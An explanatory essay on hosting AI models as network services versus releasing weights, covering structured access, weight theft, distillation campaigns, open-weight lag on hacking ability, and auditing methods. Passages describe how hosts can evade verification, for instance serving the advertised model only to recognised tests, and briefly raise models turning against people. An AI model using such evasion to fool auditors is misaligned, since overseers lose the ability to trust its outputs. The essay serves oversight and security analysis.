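# AI as a Network Service or as Copied Weights: Access, Auditing, Shutdown and the Risk of a Single Host

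## Hosted models and copied weights

The developer of an AI model can publish it as a file that anyone may copy and run, or keep the file on servers and answer requests over a network. Meta published its language model Llama 3.1 as a file, while OpenAI keeps GPT-4 on servers and sells access. This choice affects who can examine the model, who can alter it and whether anyone can still switch it off. A proposal stricter than current company practice would make the most powerful models available only as network services, with no usable copy anywhere else, and would let outsiders check what those services run.

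### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, observed that debate about "open" models has focused largely on whether developers should publish these numbers. Getting an answer from a model also requires inference software, which passes the user's input through the weights and turns the result into text. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal analysis, counts the trained model and the inference software together as the complete AI system.

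*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed to run the largest version of Llama 3.1, with about 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which hold 80 gigabytes each. At its original precision of two bytes per weight, it fills 810 gigabytes and needs eleven. An exchange of the maximum length takes another 123 gigabytes of working memory, which raises the number to twelve. At roughly $25,000 per processor in early 2025, eight cost at least $200,000 and twelve cost $300,000, excluding servers.

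Copying a large model is easier than running it. A file of 405 gigabytes fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a person can possess a model without being able to use it. This is usually the case for the largest models. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (David Bau, 2024) puts the size at which most academics stop working with models at about 100 billion weights. But people who can't afford the hardware can rent processors by the hour, or use a small model that a developer has trained on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Solaiman and colleagues mention a distilled version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, with 8 billion weights, that runs on a personal computer.

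Most people never deal with any of this. They use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model on someone else's machines and get text back. The user needs an account and pays per token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Solaiman and colleagues list GPT-4's price as $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with OpenAI covering all storage and maintenance costs. A chat website works the same way, except that the user types into a page instead of sending text from a program.

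An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A hosted model is one that users reach over a network without receiving its weights. The host is whoever operates the hardware, and may be a different organisation from the developer. A model can be both open-weight and hosted. For example, anyone can download Llama 3.1, but companies also sell API access to it, and their customers can use it without holding a copy.

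### Software as a file, software as a tool

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the most developed argument for hosting. Shevlane argues that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of weights, and with the right computer they can also use it to draft an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. Publishing the file gives away both the information and the tool, whereas an API lets people use the tool while the developer keeps the information. Shevlane therefore thought it too narrow to ask only which results to publish and which to hold back, as most AI researchers worried about misuse did at the time.

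He calls this kind of controlled lending structured access. His early example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to approved users through an API in 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about mass-produced disinformation. Another is Google's image-recognition service. The only faces it could recognise were those of a particular set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use the feature.

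Shevlane sorts the controls into two kinds. The first, use controls, govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, and others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data. It could also adopt a procedure for vetting customers and turn away those who plan to offer diagnoses.

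Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the use controls. They matter because users can easily remove use controls from a file they possess. A user with the weights can retrain the model until it learns what the developer left out. If the developer has also published the training code and data, the user can run the training again without the safety measures. Vetting customers achieves little when any of them can pass the file to someone who would have failed the vetting. The same problem arises in commercial DNA synthesis, which Shevlane uses as a comparison. A laboratory that prints DNA to order can screen each order, but someone who owns a printing machine faces no screening unless the manufacturer has built a lock into it.

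Shevlane uses DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019, to argue against the compromise of publishing most of a model and withholding the dangerous part. The researchers worried that the chatbot's replies were often offensive or biased, so they released the model without the last piece of code, which produces the text. Users who had only Microsoft's release could not generate even harmless text, while those who found substitute code online had the entire chatbot, including its offensive replies. Shevlane allows that people willing to look for the code may on average have been more responsible than the rest, but this is a crude and insecure filter.

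The code Microsoft withheld was easy to replace, but withholding something harder to replace, such as the weights, would have left users without a model. In 2019, OpenAI released small versions of GPT-2 first because it thought they would be less useful for writing fake news. They were, but they were also worse at everything else. Both developers changed how much users could do, when they wanted to control which things users could do. Shevlane argues more generally that instructions for a dual-use technology have no "sweet spot" at which the reader knows enough for the good applications only. That seems right for general-purpose language models. It is less clear for narrow systems, where a developer may be able to leave out a single skill cleanly, but nobody proposes special hosting rules for those.

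He argues that publishing information has two further drawbacks. Publishers cannot take it back if they change their minds, and recipients can pass it on to people the publishers would never have chosen. A host that requires users to log in avoids both, at least in principle.

### Three conditions

Structured access leaves room for several arrangements, among them software that runs on the user's own machine behind technical locks. The network-only proposal is narrower. It sets three conditions:

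1. Users hold no copy of the weights.
2. No usable copy exists anywhere outside the service.
3. Outsiders can check what the service runs.

A network-only model is one that people can use only through its service. A service is verifiable if outsiders can check claims about it, such as which weights produced a given answer. The proposal is for a network-only model with a verifiable service.

The demand for outside checks goes beyond what Shevlane proposes. He insists that structured access need not mean secrecy, and he wants outside researchers to study hosted models, but a developer could do everything he describes and still ask the public to trust its claim about which model is running. Someone with a downloaded file can test it today and know that it will behave the same way next month. Solaiman and colleagues list this constancy among the advantages of local hosting. Outside checks are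 meant to provide the same assurance for hosted models, whose weights the host can replace overnight without changing the web address.

Commercial APIs for closed models keep the weights away from users. Customers using GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet send and receive text but cannot host either model themselves.

Companies can claim, but not prove, that no usable copy of their weights exists elsewhere. Customers cannot check this through an API, and even the company may not know, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Shevlane counts strong defences against the theft of weights among the most basic reproduction controls. A company may also lose some of a model's value without losing the weights, since users can collect the model's answers and train a new model on them. The new model has different weights but may do much of the same work. *The Mirage of Artificial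 Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* describes small specialised models, built on such synthetic data, that compete with far more expensive ones on particular tasks.

Outside checks on hosted models are mostly missing. *OML* (2024), which proposes a different way of distributing models, lists users' inability to verify how a model behaves among the limits of closed APIs. An API does allow some tests, however. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of his argument, Shevlane points to research that measured GPT-3's truthfulness and biases using only its API. Such tests sample a service's behaviour on the day of the test. They do not establish which weights produced the answers, or whether the model produced them alone. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide further layers between user and model, such as content filters, which distort any estimate of what the model itself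 can do.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, offers far more insight into a model than a commercial API does. As Bau describes it, researchers send code to a large hosted model and can read or alter its internal workings without receiving the weights. But the first models on the service are open-weight ones such as Llama 3.1, so hosting them does not restrict access to their weights. Bau hopes to extend the same methods to closed models later.

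### What to call it, and what not to confuse it with

"Network-resident" would be a natural description of a model of this kind, but it is not an established term. The nearest idea comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent years building SingularityNET, a decentralised AI platform, and so has a stake in the argument. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he describes a system in which "the intelligence is in the network, not in the snapshot". He means that someone who copied the code would still lack the constantly updated shared knowledge, the other agents and the reputation records that make the whole network capable, and would fall further behind as the network improved. He concedes that a determined state could sometimes rebuild enough of this outside the network.

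For an ordinary language model, the claim fails at the first step because the weights are complete in themselves, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. Such a model stays network-only because someone restricts access to its weights.

Several established phrases sound similar but concern other questions. The best known is "comprehensive AI services", from K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argued against the assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals. He described general intelligence as a growing collection of services that each perform some task, including developing new services. Agents are one kind of product among many. The phrase describes how capabilities are divided up, regardless of where the weights are. Either a collection of narrow services or a single all-purpose agent could run from files downloaded to people's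 laptops or behind one company's API. Drexler deliberately leaves this open, since he tells readers to look at what a system does for people and set aside how engineers implement it.

"Network-sourced AI", a phrase from the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, describes how AI systems get their data. OpenMined's *What Is "Network Sourced" AI?* sets out a future in which hospitals, publishers and private individuals keep their records in their own repositories and release limited findings to AI systems on terms they choose. A newspaper might share the evidence behind an article without sharing the article. OpenMined most fears a future in which a handful of models have absorbed everything. A network-only model could easily be one of those, because its developer could train it on all the text they could collect and then keep the weights private. Conversely, an open-weight model on a private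 computer could query such repositories and comply with every condition their owners set. Control over what goes into a model is therefore separate from control over copies of it, and a law that secured one would not secure the other.

*AI Sessions for Network-Exposed AI-as-a-Service* (Saimler and Chraiti, 2026) proposes that mobile networks guarantee response times for AI services, including for users who are moving. *Networked AI* (2026) uses its title term to mean distributed systems that cooperate and keep learning, unlike models that are trained once and used alone.

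### Five arrangements on one scale

Most debates about model access are about downloads and APIs, which are the two ends of a range with other options between them. The table orders five options by how far the user is from having a complete, working copy of the model.

| Arrangement | Who holds the complete weights | What a user needs in order to run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Free download | Anyone who wants them | Hardware |
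| Local copy needing permission | Every user, in locked form | Hardware and the owner's permission |
| One company's API | The company | An account with that company |
| Several licensed hosts | The developer and each host | An account with any one of the hosts |
| One model sharded over many hosts | No single host | Enough hosts online and willing to take part |

Several licensed hosts come further down this order than a single company because the user no longer depends on one party. But moving from one company to several hosts also creates more complete copies, and in that respect it is a step back towards free download.

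Free download fails the proposal's conditions. *OML* favours a local copy that needs permission to run, which would let owners release the file and still control its use. Because users hold the copy, that control depends entirely on the permission check, and Shevlane calls enforcing controls on other people's computers "an uphill struggle". Unlike hosting, both arrangements let users run the model on their own hardware.

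A single company's API is the most familiar form of hosting, and it draws the complaint that hosting concentrates power. Having several licensed hosts would reduce that concentration. The developer would give its weights to a limited number of operators under contract, and users could move from one to another. Bau sketches a similar arrangement of several providers, some with technical safeguards for closed models and some acting as disinterested third parties, with the National Science Foundation's service as the first neutral host. Shevlane suggests a central platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets access to which capabilities. He had in mind small laboratories that cannot afford to build their own service. His platform separates the host from the developer, but it is still a single host, and users may depend on it more than on any one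 company. Licensing several hosts has a different drawback, which is that each additional operator increases the risk of the weights leaking.

Sharded hosting guards against leaked weights by splitting a model's layers among several parties, so a single dishonest host could steal only a fragment. But the organisation that trained the model started with a full copy, and sharding doesn't force it to delete that copy. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a related cryptographic method in which the part of the system that steers its reasoning exists only as encrypted shares, and no machine ever holds it in readable form. He says an adversary could still train an imitation by observing the network's answers for long enough.

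## Whether a model can be kept inside a service

Keeping a model on servers gives the host control over one service. It gives the host control over what the model can do only if people have no other way to get the same abilities. The argument that hosting achieves this has four premises:

1. The capability exists only in the hosted model.
2. Nobody can take the weights.
3. Nobody can cheaply rebuild the model from its answers.
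4. Nobody else releases a model that is just as good.

If a capability, such as breaking into a company's network, were available only through a service, whoever controlled the service would control who could use it. The host could cut off one person by closing an account, or everyone by shutting down the servers. Guarding the weights isn't enough to keep this control, because others could get the same capability by rebuilding the model or using a rival's release.

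### What a hosted model has to itself

On the day a company launches a leading model, the first premise is often close to true. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, and the strongest have consistently been closed, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

But a model's abilities also depend on how much computing the user pays for. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. With a budget of 2 million tokens, the model had a 50% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens, it had the same success rate on tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours.

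Someone with a weaker model can therefore make up part of the difference by spending more, and open-weight models are cheap to run. AISI priced a simulated network attack of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 attempts with DeepSeek cost as much as one with Claude.

Spending has limits on the hardest tasks. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks and K3 in none. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers could not have got these results either. At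 least for a while, some capabilities exist only in models whose weights stay with the host.

### Taking the weights

A host with millions of users has to run many groups of processors, each with a complete copy of the weights in memory. The developer also needs backups, and working copies for the staff who train the next version. A thief could steal the weights through any of these machines or anyone with access to them.

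Some copies of a model are stored on other companies' hardware. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through third-party cloud platforms as well as its own API. A cloud company that runs a model in its own data centres has to load the weights onto its machines. Contracts and encryption can limit what its employees see, but weak security at any one company that holds the weights could still expose them.

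The size of a model's file helps defenders somewhat. A 405-gigabyte file, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, takes about 54 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. If the host caps the data leaving its servers at 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes nearly four days, which gives defenders time to notice it. The cap need not slow a text service, because a thousand people each receiving 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, use only 1.6 megabits per second in total. It does not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a hard drive.

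In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to withstand. The lowest covers amateurs, the middle covers criminal groups and disloyal staff, and the highest covers top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought defences against those states would take years of further investment.

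So the second premise is plausible if the threat is ordinary criminals, but doubtful if it is a determined state. But a state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, in which case most people would still depend on the service.

### Rebuilding the model from its answers

A company that cannot steal a model can still learn from it through distillation. Its developers train a "student" model on the answers of the stronger "teacher". They can also have the teacher write out its reasoning step by step, so that the student learns the method as well as the result, or have it grade the student's attempts and train the student to earn higher grades. AI companies routinely use these techniques to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

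In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of distilling Claude without permission in "industrial-scale campaigns". By its count, the three laboratories generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns mainly targeted coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning.

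Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it described how the laboratories gained access through resellers, which ran large networks of accounts and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic also claimed to have caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

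These are Anthropic's own claims. The company says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request records and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also has an interest in the matter, because it sells the model and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for US limits on chip exports. DeepSeek accounts for about 1% of the exchanges, but the number of exchanges does not measure how much the student models learned.

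In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies and GPT, Gemini and Grok to the targets. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

Chinese officials dispute this account. They defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a US official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that Beijing has also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain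 Chinese models.

It is hard to prove that a particular model was distilled from another. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Claude Fable, then Anthropic's leading model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for this, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. However, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests distillation, but K3 could also have learned the name from Claude conversations posted online.

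The Decoder suggests that K3's poor results on the Chrome flaws are further evidence of distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill but plenty of ordinary programming. K3's scores fit this pattern, since they are strong in general but weak on hacking. Moonshot might have produced the same pattern without distillation by putting less effort into hacking. If The Decoder is right, a host can protect a capability from distillation by refusing to display it, but legitimate customers then can't use it either.

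Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and reported in The Straits Times that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing, but can preserve selected skills in a smaller system. A partial copy may be enough for the many users who want only a few skills.

A host also cannot stop distillation just by policing its own accounts, because customers can sell the answers they receive. Martindale notes that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but developers who buy conversations from third parties are much harder to catch.

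### Putting a number on exclusivity

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, offer a way to measure how well a service keeps its model to itself. They devised it for models split among many hosts, along with a technique to stop any of those hosts from assembling a full copy, but the measure also applies to an ordinary service. They call it the excludability ratio:

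excludability ratio = cost of making an equivalent model ÷ cost of training the original

Costs here are amounts of computing, expressed in money. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model. A rival that trains an equally good model from scratch also spends $200 million, so the ratio is 1. A thief who copies the weights spends nothing on training, so the ratio is 0. A third company buys answers from the service for $1 million and spends $29 million training a student model that performs equally well. Its ratio is 30 ÷ 200, or 0.15.

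The $1 million for answers is a realistic order of magnitude. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges. If each had returned 2,000 tokens, at the $30 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for output from GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, the answers would have cost $960,000. The other $29 million is invented for the example. Neither Anthropic nor its rivals have published the cost of training a student on these answers, or shown that any student equalled Claude, so outsiders can't calculate the real ratio.

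Long and colleagues consider a ratio above 0.1 very likely to be out of reach for individual attackers and small coalitions. That is reasonable for the volunteers and hobbyists they have in mind, but less reassuring when the attacker is a large company or a state, which could easily afford $30 million. The ratio shows how much the attacker saves, so the host also needs to know the attacker's total cost.

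The ratio also depends on what counts as equivalent. Long and colleagues treat a student model as equivalent to its teacher if the two score within a set tolerance of each other on a chosen test. A student could therefore be equivalent on a programming test but not on a hacking test. A host worried about one dangerous capability should calculate the ratio for that capability, because an average over all capabilities could hide how easily the dangerous one can be copied.

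They treat outright theft of the weights as extremely unlikely because they assume standard security measures are in place. They also leave out the possibility that a third party gives away an equally capable model. If that happens, anyone can download the capability, and the ratio in effect falls to 0 for everybody, however well the original host guarded its weights.

### How soon others release an equal

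Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. They usually report this as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. It has since added an index for hacking and a test of furniture assembly, both summarised in its *Open-weight models*. The table shows Epoch AI's results alongside those of AISI and Lyptus.

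| Measurement | What the models did | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many kinds of task | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many kinds of task | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder, 2026 | Hacking | About 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
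| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also have no active defenders.

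For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking ability seemed to be closing. Epoch's October figure does not continue that trend, though the two groups use different tests. AISI had warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

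Later tests gave mixed results. In the same simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. In tests by the company Vals, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of hacking tasks, while Daybreak, an OpenAI model restricted to trusted partners, completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. That gap of eight percentage points is small, given that OpenAI withholds Daybreak from the public.

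The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest, because developers can tune a model to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions a possible bias in the other direction. People who run private tests may use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting could make the models look worse than they are.

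Still, every figure in the table is between three and seven months, so the fourth premise is roughly true for about half a year, but not permanently. The delay is somewhat longer for models that run on ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year or less.

No single host or government can ensure that AI models stay inside services, because that depends on what everyone else releases. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. If American companies stopped publishing weights, GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen would still be available. Hedlin concludes that the United States should develop safer open-weight models of its own, since a ban would leave open-weight development to China.

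However, the lag could lengthen if the followers depend on the leaders. Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' progress relies in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. If so, better defences against distillation would also delay the release of open-weight models of equal capability, and the third and fourth premises would either both hold or both fail. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China could not keep up without American help. It puts China's best models six and a half months behind American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Both claims imply that the lag is partly a result of policy, but neither source shows how much longer it would be under a different policy.

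### What a lead of months is worth

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks the control offered by hosting is mostly illusory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the US Congress in 2023 that open-source AI was on a dangerous path, because nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access once the weights are public. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) replies that revocation is "in the API contract", not in the model. Revoking access therefore affects only a company's own customers, and the people Amodei worries about were never customers. They can choose among some two million open models on Hugging Face, many of which run on a laptop.

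Mozilla supports open models and signed an open letter defending them, but the objection is sound wherever an equally capable model is already public. Closing a criminal's account does little if the criminal can download a substitute the same day. Anthropic's description of the resellers suggests that revoking access can fail even against customers, since a banned user returns under a new name.

The objection is weaker for capabilities that have no public substitute yet. Most of the two million open models are no use to someone who needs a skill that only the newest closed models have. Kimi K3 failed to take full control of Chrome in any of the 41 tasks, so an attacker who wanted that result at the time would have had to use a closed model through its host, steal its weights or wait for a more capable open model.

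Supporters of hosting want to impose a delay. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Scott Alexander makes a similar point about AI systems that might turn against people in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that if closed models are safe and open ones are not, the closed ones will have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. He grants that nobody yet knows how to make closed models safe in this sense.

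Whether defenders can use the time is less certain. Finding a flaw months early with a closed model does little for people whose software updates too late. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* observed that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does. Published fixes can even help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

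The defenders also need access. If the host has approved a bank but not a small clinic, six months of preparation help only the bank. Open-weight models have the advantage here, because anybody can use them for defence. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in 2026.

If public weights lag six months behind, a model launched in January is matched by a public one in July. If the host discovers a serious danger in March, it can still withdraw capabilities that people cannot get elsewhere. By September, withdrawing the model mainly inconveniences the host's own customers. A developer that launches a stronger model every few months always controls the newest capabilities, but loses control of each older set as public models catch up.

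Keeping hosted models about six months ahead of downloadable ones is enough for some dangers, such as hacking, where defenders have an advantage over attackers for as long as they stay ahead. It is not enough for a danger that remains even when the host has a better model. If a future model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, people who had downloaded an equally capable model would still have that ability after the host built a newer one. Hosting would have given about six months to prepare, by stockpiling vaccines or screening DNA orders, but after that, shutting down the hosted model would no longer help.

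## How outsiders could check what a service runs

Users of a hosted model see only its answers and must trust the host about what produced them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a host could secretly save money: sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights at lower precision, dropping the beginning of a long conversation, shortening the model's reasoning, or returning an old answer to a similar question. Users could not detect any of these from a single answer. Regulators also worry that a host that has promised to run an approved model behind certain filters could run something else for a favoured customer.

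### Five claims

A host that wants outsiders to trust its service might try to prove any of these claims:

1. These weights produced the answer.
2. The host carried out the computation correctly.
3. The stated safeguards were on.
4. The log of requests is complete.
5. No other copy of the weights exists.

Proving one claim about what a service runs does not prove the others. A host can load the right weights but skip some of the model's layers to save time. It can run the whole model but switch off the filter that should screen the answer. It can handle every logged request properly but leave other requests out of the log. Even if the host is honest about all of this, an employee can keep a copy of the weights at home.

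Several of the methods below start with a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that the host publishes in advance. The host computes it with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of, say, 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. The host therefore can't claim later that a different file was the approved model.

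A Merkle tree lets the host reveal part of a committed file without sending all of it. The host hashes each piece of the file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one string remains. To reveal one piece out of a billion, it sends that piece and about 30 other hashes, which anyone can use to recalculate the published string. A commitment gives a checker something to compare the service with, but it does not show which file the host is running.

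### Testing the answers

The cheapest method needs no cooperation from the host. An auditor sends ordinary questions and looks for answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this in four steps:

1. The auditor collects one answer to each of a few hundred prompts.
2. The auditor runs a separate copy of the advertised model over each answer and calculates how improbable its words are. The score is the difference from what the model's own answers would average, in standard deviations.
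3. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. Honest hosts use different settings, which shift all their answers together.
4. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would explain, the host fails.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that sell access to the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They classed these services as honest based on published settings and a short test. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each service. They measured detection on batches of 200 answers, about 10% of which came from a substitute model. In 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and request type, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. An audit took two to eight minutes on one processor and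 cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

The method was worst at detecting the most tempting substitute, the previous release of the same model. With short answers from one provider, it caught the substitution only 33% of the time. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when the old model wrote a quarter of the 400 answers. Services that stored the weights at very low precision also passed when the answers were short.

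A host that knows about such tests can prepare for them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes hosts that use the advertised model only for questions they recognise as tests, or that switch at random between the advertised model and a substitute to make the substitution harder to detect.

An auditor needs a model's weights to check that a service is running that model, which is an obstacle when the model is available only over a network. An approved auditor could hold a copy, but that would be one more copy that could leak. Outsiders without the weights can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. This may show that something has changed, but not whether the original model was the advertised one.

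### How many answers to check

Suppose an auditor could tell with certainty whether the right model produced a given answer. If the host uses a cheaper model for a fraction f of its answers, a randomly chosen answer is genuine with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching the host at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the host substitutes 1% of its answers, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99^300). As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes 3 ÷ f checks, where f is the fraction of answers substituted, so a 10% substitution takes about 30 checks and a 0.1% substitution about 3,000. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many answers a large service gives, so a handful of auditors could watch a host with millions of customers.

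The calculation assumes that the host can't predict which answers the auditor will check, and that the auditor is looking for widespread cheating. If the host deceives one customer whose requests make up a millionth of the traffic, 300 random checks will almost certainly miss it, so that customer has to check their own answers.

Real checks also make mistakes. If a check recognises only half of the substituted answers, 300 checks catch a 1% substitution 78% of the time. False alarms are a worse problem, because a check that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine answers will reject at least one of 300 answers from an honest host about 95% of the time. The auditor therefore can't treat a single failure as proof and has to set a threshold, as Mei and colleagues do. At 200 requests, a perfect check would miss a 10% substitution less than once in a billion audits, while theirs missed the closest substitute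 two times out of three.

Rounding is one reason for such mistakes. Computers usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

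Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the order in which a host adds numbers can depend on the software and on how many requests it processes together. Different chips also divide up the work differently. The effect is usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, rounding can decide which comes next, and that word affects the rest of the answer. Two honest hosts with the same weights can therefore give different answers to the same question.

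*DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical test of what a host runs. The host states its weights, precision, sampling settings and random seed. The verifier repeats the calculation and tests whether rounding alone could explain any differences. This is much more sensitive than judging the text, but Song points out that the verifier needs the weights, the full conversation and the seed, which customers of a closed model never have. A host could also cheat within whatever allowance the verifier makes for rounding.

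### Spot checks inside the computation

An auditor can also check part of the calculation behind a single answer. A neural network calculates in layers. Each node takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function. The list of all these numbers is the trace. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a random part of it:

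1. At the end of training, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. For each question, the host sends its answer together with a commitment to the trace.
3. The client picks a random path from the output back to the input, with one node in each layer.
4. For every node on the path, the host reveals the node's value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
5. The client recalculates each of these nodes and rejects the answer if any of them is wrong.

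The host has to commit to the trace before it learns the path, so it can't alter only the part the client will see. Checking a path is more complicated than checking isolated nodes, but a path always crosses the late layers, where Anchuri and colleagues found that related models diverge after calculating nearly the same numbers in their early layers. The path also ends at the client's own question, which the host can't change.

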